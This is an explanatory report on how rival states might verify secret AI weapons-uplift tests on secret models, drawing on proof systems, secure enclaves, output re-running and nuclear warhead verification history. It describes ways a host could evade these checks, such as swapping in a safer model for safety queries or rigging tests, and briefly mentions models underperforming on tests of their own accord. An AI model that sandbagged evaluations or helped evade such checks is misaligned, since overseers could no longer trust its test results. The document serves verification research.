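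Two months later, proving the output of the largest models no longer looked infeasible. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which can prove the output of Llama 4 Maverick, a published model with 400.7 billion parameters. Maverick appears to be the largest model with published proving times, but it may not be the largest model made provable, because *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) had already described a provable version of a DeepSeek model. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. It has also released the code, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, so a suspicious government can study it.

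The table compares FlashProve with Sable, using Solberg's figures for both.

| Feature | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model proved | 400.7 billion parameters | 32 billion |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Longest text per proof | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What it checks | One token by default | Every token of the reply |
| Speed on one GPU | About 111 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
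| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | 111 to 500 MB |

Maverick is easier to prove than its size suggests, because it uses only 16 billion of its parameters for any one token. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve still takes 71 to 93 times as long to prove a text as an ordinary server takes to read it, which is tolerable for a short test. A multiple-choice answer is a single token, so FlashProve's default check is enough. At 111 tokens a second, one GPU could prove 200 such answers in about half an hour.

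Long answers are harder to prove. Current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they reply, but FlashProve can handle only 1,024 tokens, including the question. Sable could handle 200 replies of 16,384 tokens each in about 22 hours on one GPU, at least for a 32-billion-parameter model. A 4,096-token request to Sable costs about 6.4 cents at public prices, so a thousand would cost $64. But Sable's proofs each reveal a little about the model, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would give away the weights. For now, a host with a secret model can keep it hidden only when proving short answers.

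Both systems also run their proofs on a slightly altered version of the model. Rounding in ordinary AI calculations varies slightly from machine to machine, so the engineers rewrite the model in whole numbers to make every step exact. FlashProve's version chose a different next token from the original in 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. The effect on test scores may be smaller. Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on a general knowledge test. A difference of that size could still change a result close to the threshold, as compression could in the Cambridge prototype.

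Song's own system checks the model exactly as the provider runs it, including rounding, by testing a random sample of the steps. Its default settings allow errors in just under half of the computation. Lowering that limit to 10% would take about 6.6 times as many samples. So far, Song's full proofs for secret weights have covered only models much smaller than Maverick.

None of these improvements removes the main limitation for a weapons test. The proof can hide the weights from the inspector, but the host can read every question because it runs the test on its own computers. This does no harm if the host wrote the test. A proof could then hide both the model and the questions from the inspector, but the inspector would need some other reason to believe the questions were hard enough.

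An inspector that writes the test has to give the questions to the host. If the inspector waits until the host has committed to a model, the host can't train that version to fail. But the host would keep a copy of hazardous material, and the inspector could never safely reuse the questions.

The table sets out what each method protects, and what the inspector has to believe.

| Method | Can the host read the test? | Can the inspector read the model? | The inspector must trust |
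|---|---|---|---|
| Hashed answers | Questions yes; answers if guessable | No | The host's word |
| Secure enclave | Not if the chip is sound | Not if the chip is sound | The chip, its maker and its surroundings |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | No | The mathematics and the checking program |

The enclave is the only option that can hide both the inspector's test from the host and the host's model from the inspector. It is also the only one that depends on a particular company's chip.

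### Who made the chip?

British and Norwegian engineers could jointly design an instrument for measuring plutonium, and a treaty could let inspectors take home random copies of it to dismantle. Neither is practical with a modern AI chip, which has billions of transistors and is designed by one company that closely guards the design. The two states have to use the chip as supplied.

Most of the enclaves described so far depend on keys held by American companies. Intel and NVIDIA made the chips for the Gemini evaluation, and Amazon provided the enclaves for the Cambridge prototype. Baker and colleagues also list Huawei among the companies that have built enclave features or announced plans for them. In each case, the maker's certificates distinguish a genuine chip from an imitation. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the whole chain of trust breaks if a maker mishandles its certification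 keys, because an attestation would no longer show that it came from a real enclave.

A Chinese inspector checking an American model on American chips has to trust that the chip maker has not shared its keys with the American government. An American inspector checking a Chinese model on Huawei chips has to trust Huawei in the same way. If the inspector supplies the chips instead, the host has to trust a rival's hardware with its most valuable software. Baker and colleagues identify distrust of the other side's supply chain as a particular problem for checks between the United States and China.

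Where the chips are kept matters as much as who made them. A host will normally want to keep its model in its own data centre, where its engineers can handle the chips for as long as they like. Scher and Thiergart point out that NVIDIA did not design its enclaves to withstand advanced physical attacks. Researchers have broken comparable hardware many times, often with physical access and sometimes on small budgets. One specialist told Baker and colleagues that researchers had defeated every dedicated security module they had obtained, and leading AI chips don't have such modules. Intel counted 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's enclaves and related security features.

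Some products have become much harder to break over the years, and makers can repair many faults with new software, so these findings don't show that every government can already break into every enclave. But a state intelligence service has more money, time and skill than a university team, and no reason to publish what it finds. Scher and Thiergart concluded that existing hardware may not be secure enough for checks between states. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues also expected current versions to be hackable. The Gemini evaluation doesn't change that judgement, because nobody involved was trying to break in.

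If an enclave is broken, the host might read the questions or forge a pass, and the inspector might copy the weights. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several makers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely. If two enclaves each have an independent 10% chance of being broken, there is a 1% chance that both are broken, which could let a host forge matching results, and a 19% chance that at least one is broken and could leak. A host that cares more about protecting its weights than about convincing the inspector would probably refuse to use several enclaves.

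Better chips would help, but faults built into the hardware can't be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million NVIDIA H100s would cost $120 billion. That figure applies to monitoring every large computer in a country. An uplift test needs only a few machines, so the two states could afford to build or select those with unusual care.

They could also rely on physical security around the computers instead of on the chip. Baker and colleagues describe a computer cluster that the inspecting side supplies, secures and operates, while the host controls everything around it. The host blocks radio signals, limits what leaves by cable, supervises the operators and makes sure nobody walks out with a storage device. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* likewise prefers evaluation on computers cut off from all networks, with zero-knowledge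 proofs as an alternative once they mature.

This arrangement resembles the way inspectors and hosts have shared a warhead facility, but the computer is harder to dispose of afterwards. A host can keep a radiation detector that has measured its warhead, because the only secret inside is the host's. A computer that has run a hidden test on a hidden model may still contain both the test and the model, so neither side can let the other keep it. It would probably be safest to destroy the computer's memory with both sides watching.

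## Checking that the model and the test are genuine

Even a perfect enclave would prove only that some model took some test. A host could load a small chatbot in place of its best model, or write 200 questions that nobody can answer, and the enclave would correctly sign a pass. The inspector needs separate evidence that the tested model is the one in use and that the test can distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one.

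### Matching the tested model to the one in use

Scher and Thiergart suggest having the chip hash the model's weights and the code that runs them, once during the test and again in normal service. If the signed hashes match, the files are identical. This is easier than comparing warheads, because TRIS has to allow for differences between genuine weapons of the same type, whereas copies of a file should be exactly the same.

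Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so comparing hashes doesn't show whether a change was large or small. Developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. Anthropic also ran some biology tests on a version without refusal training, whose hash would not match the released model's. Scher and Thiergart propose an audit trail, a cryptographically protected record of changes, which could show that the released model differs from the tested one in only a few ways. But a small change to the file can greatly change what the model will do, so the two states would need to agree on which changes require a new test.

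*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a design for such a trail in arms control, in which each warhead has a "passport". Whenever the warhead moves or goes for maintenance, its owner issues a commitment to the new record, linked to the previous one so that nobody can rewrite the history. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the change obeys the treaty. From time to time, the other side picks an old commitment and asks the owner to open it. Each commitment combines an American and a Russian hash function, and stays secure as long as either function does.

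A model's passport could record when the host trained, tested, copied, altered or deleted each version. Perry and Zhukov expect warhead records to be accurate because the owners use the same databases to track their own weapons. A company also has to know which model it is running, but losing track of a spare copy would be much less alarming than losing track of a warhead. A commitment also doesn't show that the record was true to begin with.

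The commitment also has to cover the software around the model. Baker and colleagues warn that a host's code could switch to a safer model whenever a question is about safety. The hash of the safer model's weights and its test score would both be correct, but users asking about other things would get answers from a different model.

To link the commitment to everyday use, Baker and colleagues propose that chips sign a certificate for each job, stating which model produced which output from which input. The host could hide a job by deleting its certificate, so the chip might also keep a count that the host can't reset. Alternatively, the inspector could add up the computing time on the certificates and compare it with the time the chips were available.

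This kind of accounting works better for large jobs than for small ones. If it is accurate to 1%, a data centre with 10,000 chips could still have 100 chips doing undeclared work. The Gemini model in Google's evaluation fitted on a single chip. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for activities that use thousands of chips, and accept that small deployments could go undetected within the margin of error of sensors such as power meters.

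### Re-running a sample of past answers

An inspector can test the records by picking past answers at random and running the same questions through the committed model again. If a different model wrote the originals, the new answers should differ. But the committed model's own answers can also vary between runs, because rounding depends on the order in which the chip adds numbers, and that order can change with the machine's workload. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one large model gave 80 different answers when asked the same question 1,000 times, even though the software always chose the highest-scoring token.

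Their method, Token-DiFR, allows for this. A model gives every possible next token a score. The software usually adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the host has recorded the seed, the number that generates the noise, the checking equipment can recreate the same noise. It feeds the recorded answer through the model and calculates a margin for each token:

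margin = (score + noise of the token the re-run prefers) − (score + noise of the recorded token)

The margin is zero when the two tokens are the same, as they were more than 98% of the time in honest runs. It is small when rounding changes a close choice, and large when the committed model would hardly ever have chosen the recorded token. The equipment averages the margins over many tokens and compares the average with a limit based on honest runs on trusted machines.

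Karvonen and colleagues tested this method on three published models with up to 30 billion parameters, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It could identify a model compressed to 4 bits per parameter almost perfectly from 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words. Milder compression of the model's working memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. An entirely different model should be easier to detect than either kind of compression.

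The result depends partly on what counts as an honest run. For the largest of the three models, one common software package produced differences about as large as those from the milder compression. The team reasonably left that package out of its main baseline, but a treaty would have to list the acceptable machines and software in advance. Otherwise, a host could blame any mismatch on its software.

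Re-running the model to check an answer requires its weights, so the check has to run in an enclave or on computers that both sides guard. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to reduce the work. The provider saves and hashes the numbers that pass between blocks of the model's layers, and the checker picks one block and recomputes only that block in an enclave.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that a check on internal numbers alone can't establish which model wrote the text. A host could have a strong secret model write an answer, then run that text through a weak declared model and save the resulting numbers, which would pass the check. Checking the tokens against the recorded seed should expose this, because the weak model would often have chosen different tokens with that seed.

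Sampling also detects widespread cheating much better than rare cheating. If a secret model wrote 1% of the recorded answers, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. If it wrote one in 10,000, the chance would be 3%. A weapons programme might need only a few hundred conversations, and it would probably keep them out of the records.

The host also has to store its users' conversations until the inspector has chosen a sample. Baker and colleagues estimate that this would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model. Privacy is a bigger concern, and they suggest keeping the data for perhaps only a few days. The inspector could choose from a list of hashes without seeing the conversations themselves.

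### A missile and a server

Hecla and Danagoulian propose that inspectors arrive unannounced, pick a warhead at random from a deployed missile, and share custody of it with the host from then on. The AI counterpart would be to pick a model at random from those in service. At a data centre, inspectors could choose a server that is answering customers' questions and hash the model in its memory. A company that gave its customers a much weaker model would probably lose them, so the hash would be good evidence of which model the public can use.

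Testing an AI model would give much weaker evidence of what else the host has than inspecting a warhead does. Unlike a warhead, a model can be in two places at once, because the host can copy the file to another building and leave the original running. The host can also replace the file on a server while the inspectors are still at the gate. Altering a model takes only more training, which could begin the day after the test, whereas altering a warhead takes a specialised factory.

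Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting copying through security strong enough to keep the weights inside monitored data centres, or encryption that lets only certain chips use them. They also suggest looking for outside evidence of a stronger model, such as unexplained economic gains. Intelligence agencies might notice a powerful model in wide use, but they could easily miss one that the host used only for cyber operations or AI research.

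### Is it a real test?

An inspector who can't read the questions can't tell whether a test is hard or measures nothing. The Princeton warhead protocol has a similar limitation, because two matching empty containers would pass it just as two matching warheads would.

A host that writes the test can lower its model's score by including questions with no right answer. If line L is 60% and 20 of the 200 questions have no right answer, a model that gets 66% of the others right will score 59.4% overall and pass. An inspector that writes the test could cheat by including trivial questions that push a harmless model's score over the line.

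The other side can check for this by sampling. The author first commits to each question and its answer separately, adding random filler as on the punched template card. The other side then picks some items at random, the author opens them, and experts judge whether the questions are sensible and the answers correct. If 20 of the 200 items are worthless and the experts open 20, the chance of finding at least one is:

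P = 1 − C(180, 20) / C(200, 20) ≈ 0.89

C(200, 20) is the number of ways to choose 20 items from 200, and C(180, 20) is the number of ways to choose 20 from the 180 good ones. The table shows how the chance changes with sample size.

| Items opened | 5 of 200 worthless | 20 of 200 worthless |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 66% |
| 20 | 41% | 89% |
| 40 | 68% | 99% |

Five worthless items are harder to find but do less damage, because they would help only a model that gets between 60% and about 61.5% of the good questions right.

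The main drawback of sampling is that it exposes the opened items. After one inspection, the other side has read 20 hazardous questions with their answers, and the side that wrote them can't safely use them again. At 20 items per inspection, ten inspections would use up the whole test. The two states could limit access to a few experts in a guarded room, but the experts would remember what they read.

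Sampling would also miss a more careful fraud. A host could write 1,000 good questions, try them all on its model in private, and commit only to the 200 on which the model did worst. Every question opened for inspection would be sound. To guard against this, each state could write half the test, and the model would have to score below the threshold on both halves.

### Models of known strength

The inspector can also check a hidden test by running it on other models. The two states would choose several published models whose abilities both already know, and run the test on them in the same enclave before testing the host's model. The table gives invented scores for a test with four options per question, where pure guessing scores 25%.

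| Hidden test | Weak reference model | Middling reference model | Strong reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 30% | 50% | 75% |
| No right answers | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Trivial questions | 95% | 98% | 99% |

Only the sound test distinguishes between the models, and an inspector can see this without reading any questions. This comparison is the nearest AI equivalent of a warhead template. It is only a proposal, and there appears to be no published trial of it on a test that the inspector could not read.

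Using a published model as the reference avoids one of the worst difficulties with the golden warhead, because neither state has to accept the other's word about the reference. Both can download the model, confirm that the hashes match and test it at home for as long as they like. The method is less precise than a radiation template, though. Suppose a reference model should score 70% on a sound test. With 200 questions, its score will usually fall between 64% and 76% by chance. If 20 of the questions are worthless, its expected score drops to 63%, but its actual score would fall below that range only about 60% of the time. Opening 20 questions as well would raise the chance of catching the fraud to about 96%, but it would expose those questions.

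A dishonest test author could also study the published models and choose questions that give the expected scores. The inspector could respond by secretly training one of the models further, so that the author can't predict its score. Marleau and colleagues raised the similar possibility of having the inspector supply some of the test objects when checking warheads.

At least one reference model should be capable enough to fail the weapons-uplift test, to confirm that the light can turn red. For warhead templates, Tewell listed as an open question whether a host needs to demonstrate a "true negative", a false item that the equipment rejects. An AI check should probably include one, since a published model costs almost nothing to run. The states should still settle the list of reference models in advance, because testing endless variations would expose the answer key.

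A model can underperform on a test because someone designed it to, because it does so on its own, or because the testers' elicitation is weak. Reference models offer little protection against this because they are used to check the test and the equipment, not the host's model or how the testers use it.

### After a red light

Warhead specialists have not settled what should happen when a genuine item fails the test, which Tewell also listed as an open question. Hecla and Danagoulian treat a mismatch with the template as a sign of attempted cheating, but Göttsche and Kirchner allow for innocent causes, such as shielding around the warhead. They expect an honest host to offer another method of measurement or declare the shielding, because it wants credit for a real warhead. They also say the inspector should have reasons to trust the method beyond the host's assurances.

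Their approach seems more workable for AI, because a model close to the line will sometimes fail by chance. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* proposes that the treaty fix the statistical test, its threshold and the measuring time in advance. The rule for repeating a test should also be fixed in advance, because it strongly affects who benefits from chance. The table compares three repeat rules for a 200-question test with the line at 60%. The second test uses 200 new questions and takes place only if the model fails the first.

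| Rule | Model with a true score of 58% fails | Model with a true score of 62% passes |
|---|---|---|
| One test only | 31% | 26% |
| Second test, and either pass counts | 9% | 45% |
| Second test, and the average counts | 16% | 32% |

Counting either pass favors an honest host but lets through nearly half of the models that should fail. Averaging halves the false alarms and adds only six points to the false passes, so it looks like the best compromise of the three. More questions would help both sides, if the author can write them.

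The host should be able to ask for one repeat after a red light, within the yearly quota of runs. The inspector should be able to ask for one repeat after a green light only if something specific is wrong, such as a hash that doesn't match. An inspector who could repeat every passed test would eventually get a failure by chance.

Some false alarms should be possible to clear without opening either secret. The two sides could work through these steps in order:

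1. Compare the hashes of the model, the test and the software with the agreed ones, in case someone loaded the wrong file.
2. Run the reference models again. If their scores have moved as well, the fault is probably in the equipment.
3. Repeat the test with new questions and average the two scores.
4. Use a different hidden test, perhaps from a third party. This corresponds to the alternative measurement that Göttsche and Kirchner expect an honest host to offer.

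If the result is still unclear, each further step is more burdensome for the host. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides, followed by a focused investigation of the suspicious site or activity. After that, the equipment could release more than a pass or fail result. The host's own employees could inspect the declared material, and as a last resort the inspector could read the host's code, which would break the secrecy the check was meant to protect. In an emergency, the inspector could demand that the host switch off some or all of its AI computers during the investigation.

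A host might also fail the test on purpose. Marleau and colleagues note that a state could do this as a threat or to keep others guessing. They recall that Saddam Hussein said he wanted his neighbours to believe that Iraq had nuclear weapons. A government might want its rivals to think that its AI model is formidable. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for ambiguous results, so that a state can't hide a serious violation among several doubtful ones. For an uplift test, the penalty could be to keep the model out of use until it passes, however the host explains the red light.

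## Whether rival states would accept such a check

Rules for handling a red light matter only if two governments have agreed to the check. With warheads, the United States and Russia came closest to such an agreement in the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002. The initiative produced a nearly complete legal text and, years later, a working instrument, but it never led to an inspection.

### How the Trilateral Initiative ended

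Russia first proposed the Trilateral Initiative, according to *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021). Russia and the United States had more plutonium and enriched uranium than their shrinking arsenals needed, and they wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to confirm that the surplus would never go back into weapons. Existing arrangements could not do this. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project throughout its six years, points out in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the United States had put ten tonnes of enriched uranium and two tonnes of plutonium under IAEA monitoring in 1993 but could withdraw them at will.

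The negotiators agreed to accept secret weapon parts without having inspectors try to confirm that they were weapon parts. AVNG's three lights therefore describe plutonium and do not identify a warhead. Accepting only material with no secrets left in it would have meant waiting while each country converted its weapon parts. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, reports that identifying warheads by model, or following each one from the moment it left its missile, seemed too great a risk to security.

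By November 2001, Shea writes, the United States and Russia were very close to agreeing on a model text. In September 2002 they declared the work complete. Their joint working group reported that it had found "no technical problem" that would prevent IAEA verification. The two governments told their experts to begin discussing further cooperation without delay, but the three parties never met in that format again.

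Russia had meanwhile made the instrument unnecessary at the new Mayak store, where it was most needed. The Americans wanted to submit whole plutonium cores, while the Russians wanted to melt theirs into two-kilogram balls. Melting a core destroys its shape and replaces its secret mass with a known one. Once Russia had decided to send only unclassified forms to Mayak, there was no weapon design there to hide from inspectors. *Consolidating fissile materials in Russia's nuclear complex* (Podvig, 2009) describes containers that each hold two of the balls. According to Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, a 2003 directive had limited the store to 25 tonnes of plutonium and sent the uranium elsewhere.

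The table shows diplomatic and engineering developments side by side. The dates for the instrument come from *AVNG System Objectives and Concept*, by Razinkov, Livke and colleagues.

| Date | Diplomacy | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| September 1996 | Initiative begins | None |
| November 2001 | Model agreement nearly complete | Contract for AVNG signed on the 30th |
| September 2002 | Initiative ends | Work continues under a separate agreement |
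| July 2007 | Mayak store starts accepting plutonium | Unfinished |
| May 2009 | Talks continue on what the United States may check at Mayak | Nearly ready |
| June 2009 | No agreement for AVNG to serve | Demonstrated at Sarov |

NTI's *Mayak Production Association* puts the opening of the store in 2006, but on either date it opened years before AVNG was ready.

No state has yet confirmed the dismantling of another's warheads under a treaty. South Africa is the nearest case. It dismantled its few weapons by itself, and the IAEA then reconstructed what had happened. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) credits the IAEA's success to access "any time, anywhere". South Africa had given up its whole programme, so it had much less to protect than a country that dismantles some warheads and keeps the rest.

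### Politics, money, secrets and the equipment

People who worked on the Initiative mostly blame politics. Shea recalls that the Bush administration did not support the disarmament agenda that included the Initiative, and that the Putin administration was less enthusiastic than its predecessor. Russia's representative at the IAEA asked Moscow for permission to negotiate an agreement and did not get it, according to Cliff and colleagues. A separate US-Russian agreement on plutonium disposal in 2000 also drew attention away from the Initiative. The IAEA, supposedly an equal partner, heard of that agreement only when the talks were almost over.

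These accounts agree, but they are not independent, since Cliff and colleagues quote Shea, and Mayhew interviewed him. Shea spent six years on the project and may also prefer to think that politicians ended it. Still, Moscow's refusal is a specific event that is hard to explain as an engineering problem.

Cost seems a weak explanation. The only estimate Mayhew found, an unofficial one, was about $10 million a year for equipment, inspectors and travel. The parties never agreed on an official figure or on who would pay, though in 1999 the IAEA's director general had listed five ways to raise the money. Two nuclear powers could have afforded $10 million a year, and the United States kept paying for AVNG long after the Initiative ended. *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001) argued for inspecting secret forms partly because the alternative, converting them first, would be slow and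 expensive.

Secrecy limited the Initiative from the beginning. The working group reviewed every measurement method it could find and concluded that all of them could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. It therefore needed an information barrier even for its modest task. Russia may have preferred melted balls because it normally melted old cores, rather than because it distrusted the barrier. Podvig notes that Russia continually remakes the nuclear parts of its weapons and probably keeps no large stock of spare cores.

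The parties also struggled over who could examine the equipment. Shea describes the Russian position in a chapter of *Addressing Disparities in a Non-Discriminatory Fissile Material Treaty* (2017), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. Russian security officials would examine anything the IAEA brought, for up to 18 months. If they rejected it, they would not say why and would probably keep it. If they approved it, the IAEA could no longer be sure that nobody had altered it, because looking inside again would cancel the approval.

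The three parties' answer was to design the equipment together, using processors built for this one purpose that nobody could reprogram. They would watch every stage of manufacture and pick parts and whole systems at random for separate testing. Shea presents this as the way forward they had found, and Mayhew thinks it might have worked given more time. Cliff and colleagues list authentication among the questions still unresolved when the work ended, along with what to do about an item that failed the check. The IAEA could have refused to accept such an item, but it had no power to investigate further.

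The working group therefore seems to have meant by "no technical problem" that it could eventually solve any problem it saw. In the later chapter, Shea judged that none of the four methods then under study, including the one behind AVNG, was suitable for immediate use.

Politics probably explains why the work stopped in 2002. But signing an agreement that year would not have led to inspections soon, because Russia had held the contract for the instrument for less than a year. The instrument was not finished until 2009, partly because the plutonium reference samples were hard to make. A treaty with a deadline might have shortened those seven and a half years, but hardly to a few months.

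### The argument for starting before there is a treaty

Mayhew concludes from those dates that governments don't pay for verification research when no treaty is in sight. When leaders do want a treaty, the tools aren't ready, and the leaders may lose interest before the tools are finished. Mayhew therefore recommends that laboratories keep working together whatever the political climate. AVNG is the best evidence that they can, because Russian scientists finished it with American money after both governments had dropped the plan it was meant for.

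The test ban offers a more successful example. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that negotiators later wrote into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty has not entered into force, but much of its monitoring network is running.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) applies a similar argument to AI. It reviews how three groups of agreements were verified: those against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arms, and test bans. The strongest verification system in each group had no known major failure, and each had followed a weaker one. Inspectors of civil nuclear programmes started with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the two superpowers inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones.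 When Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, governments tightened the rules.

Baker concludes that with enough preparation, checking an AI treaty need not be harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. Governments would need ways to inspect AI chips without exposing what runs on them, and a limited first system they could expand quickly if they later wanted more.

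This is encouraging, but the successful systems counted missiles, tracked nuclear material or monitored for explosions. None of them measured a warhead, and measuring a warhead is the closer parallel to running a secret test on a secret model. Baker's proposals also concern the training of large models on thousands of chips. An inspector could confirm how much computing a training run used without learning whether the finished model helps people make weapons.

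Governments that start early on AI also have to allow for how quickly the models change. Plutonium emits the same gamma rays it did in 1996, so AVNG was still usable even though it arrived late. A test designed around one year's models could be useless seven years later. It is worth developing the parts that don't depend on a particular model early, such as rules for examining equipment, commitments to hidden questions and trials with published models. Two governments could rehearse all of these without revealing any secrets.

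### The argument that technique was never the obstacle

Information barriers have been in development for more than thirty years, but no treaty has used one. One could conclude that governments had good enough instruments all along but did not want the treaty. Several specialists come close to saying this, though none puts it so flatly. Cliff and colleagues write that science and technology can do little to change the political conditions for disarmament. Shea attributes two decades without negotiations on a fissile material treaty mainly to the nuclear-armed states' lack of interest in starting them.

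The history of American and Russian treaties supports this view. The agreements of the 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 included a 74-page inspection protocol. In 2002, the year the Trilateral Initiative ended, the two countries signed a treaty on strategic warheads with no verification provisions of its own, although they could still use those of the 1991 treaty. In 2010, New START restored detailed inspections. Technology improved throughout, while the demand for verification rose, fell and rose again with relations between the two governments.

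The United States and Russia also accepted extensive inspection when both wanted a deal. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted weapons-grade uranium and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel. American monitors checked documents, took measurements and kept instruments running at the sites, according to Mayhew and colleagues. Podvig estimates that Russia had diluted about 340 tonnes by mid-2008. Russia was being paid, and it had less to hide because the monitors tracked the uranium rather than the warheads it came from.

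In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues tried to measure how much danger and politics each matter. They scored the strength of verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, using features such as how far inspectors could go and whether a host could refuse them.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (1991) | 58.7 |
| New START (2010) | 56.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.5 |
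| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, but there were large exceptions. For example, biological weapons are extremely dangerous, but the convention against them has almost no verification. The team thinks political conditions explain such cases better than danger does. The highest scores went mostly to treaties between Washington and Moscow, where both sides had the same reasons to demand inspections and the same ability to insist on them.

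The study came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and its scores depend on weights the team chose. The pattern is suggestive, but the team did not test its political explanation statistically. For AI, the team expects reporting duties and agreed triggers for closer inspection, but little deep access to the models.

However, thirty years without use don't show that the instruments were good enough. No treaty required them, so no government had to decide whether to rely on a green light for its security. Kütt and Glaser judged in 2019 that no barrier had yet satisfied both host and inspector. If Washington and Moscow had agreed to count every warhead, they would almost immediately have faced the problem of trusting the equipment.

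On this view, rival states would have to reach a political bargain on AI before a computer for checking it would be useful. Two rivals may have a better reason to agree on uplift than on warheads, because neither wants a terrorist group to get help with weapons from a publicly available model. A government would give up little by showing that such a model doesn't provide this help, and much more by accepting a limit on models its own military uses. Daley adds that a country expecting a lasting lead in AI would have no reason to join a scheme that warns its rival.

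### The argument that better checks create new fears

Daley's main claim is that the usual problems of verification reinforce one another, and that AI makes this worse. A government fears what a rival could learn from an inspection, so it restricts the data it provides. The rival is then less certain that the government is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which revive the original fear of spying. Better analysis software doesn't end the cycle, because it can extract more secrets from the same records as it finds more cheating. A cautious government must also consider what its rival's future models might extract from data it hands over today.

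Opponents of a full nuclear test ban used doubts about detection to argue against it. A country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavern, but how well this would work depends on the rock, the construction and the other traces the project would leave. Opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and argued that any remaining chance of evasion was unacceptable. The 1963 test ban treaty did not cover underground tests.

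Daley's argument is about monitoring large training runs, but a hidden uplift test could produce the same cycle. An inspector who doubts the host's test will ask to see more of its questions. Each question shown reveals some weapons knowledge, so the host offers fewer, and the inspector's doubts grow. Domestic opponents of the agreement can point out that the inspector hasn't read most of the test.

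Daley proposes that the inspected side be able to confirm exactly what a monitoring system collects, keeps and releases. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six limited tasks, but Daley accepts that this does not show that a whole system could withstand a hostile state. Daley also wants experts to test ways of cheating under rules fixed in advance and to publish how uncertain the results are, so that opponents can't invent a new technical objection whenever agreement is near.

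The cycle is plausible but not inevitable. American and Soviet negotiators went from relying on satellites to agreeing to detailed inspections on each other's territory in less than twenty years, and Mayhew and colleagues find that verification has generally become more intrusive over time. Some methods add assurance without revealing more. In the Princeton protocol, the inspector's random choice of detector makes cheating riskier and discloses nothing about the warhead. Daley's warning applies most to checks that depend on reading more of the secret. Two states could weaken the cycle by relying more on random selection and models of known strength, and less on revealing test questions.

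### Where governments stand in late 2026

Governments still study how to verify warheads, but mostly in exercises among states on fairly good terms. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification has brought together states with and without nuclear weapons since 2014. The United Kingdom, the United States, Norway and Sweden continued the research on managed access and information barriers as the Quad from 2015 to 2019. In 2024 the United Nations General Assembly began setting up a group of scientific and technical experts, which should start work in 2027.

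Cooperation between American and Russian weapons laboratories had almost disappeared by 2021, according to Mayhew. In 2016 Russia suspended the plutonium agreement that had competed with the Trilateral Initiative, and it has since formally withdrawn, as The Moscow Times' *How Russia Tried to Con the U.S. Out of Money* (2025) reported.

Cooperation on AI testing began among friendly governments. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union, but not China, launched a network of national AI safety institutes. Its first joint exercise used Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had already published, so the testers had no secret weights to protect. Also in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement included no way to verify compliance.

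Singapore's institute went further when it tested Google's unpublished Gemini model in a secure enclave. This is the closest official trial so far to the check that two rivals would need, because a government body tested a secret model from another country. But Google took part willingly, and Singapore and the United States are not adversaries.

The more ambitious designs come from outside government. Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues, and Anthropic have all proposed parts of a system that states could use to check one another's AI. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compared 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI versions. Krawec rated a public database of news, research and company announcements as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Krawec gave voluntary reports by developers a middle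 rating, and rated a compulsory inventory of data-centre hardware low because no international body has the authority to demand such an inventory.

In August 2026, Daley was still recommending that states begin joint testing. Daley suggests short rounds of parallel national or unofficial exercises, in which agencies, AI companies, chip makers and independent scientists would test what a system can detect, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. Governments could start these exercises before agreeing on any limit.
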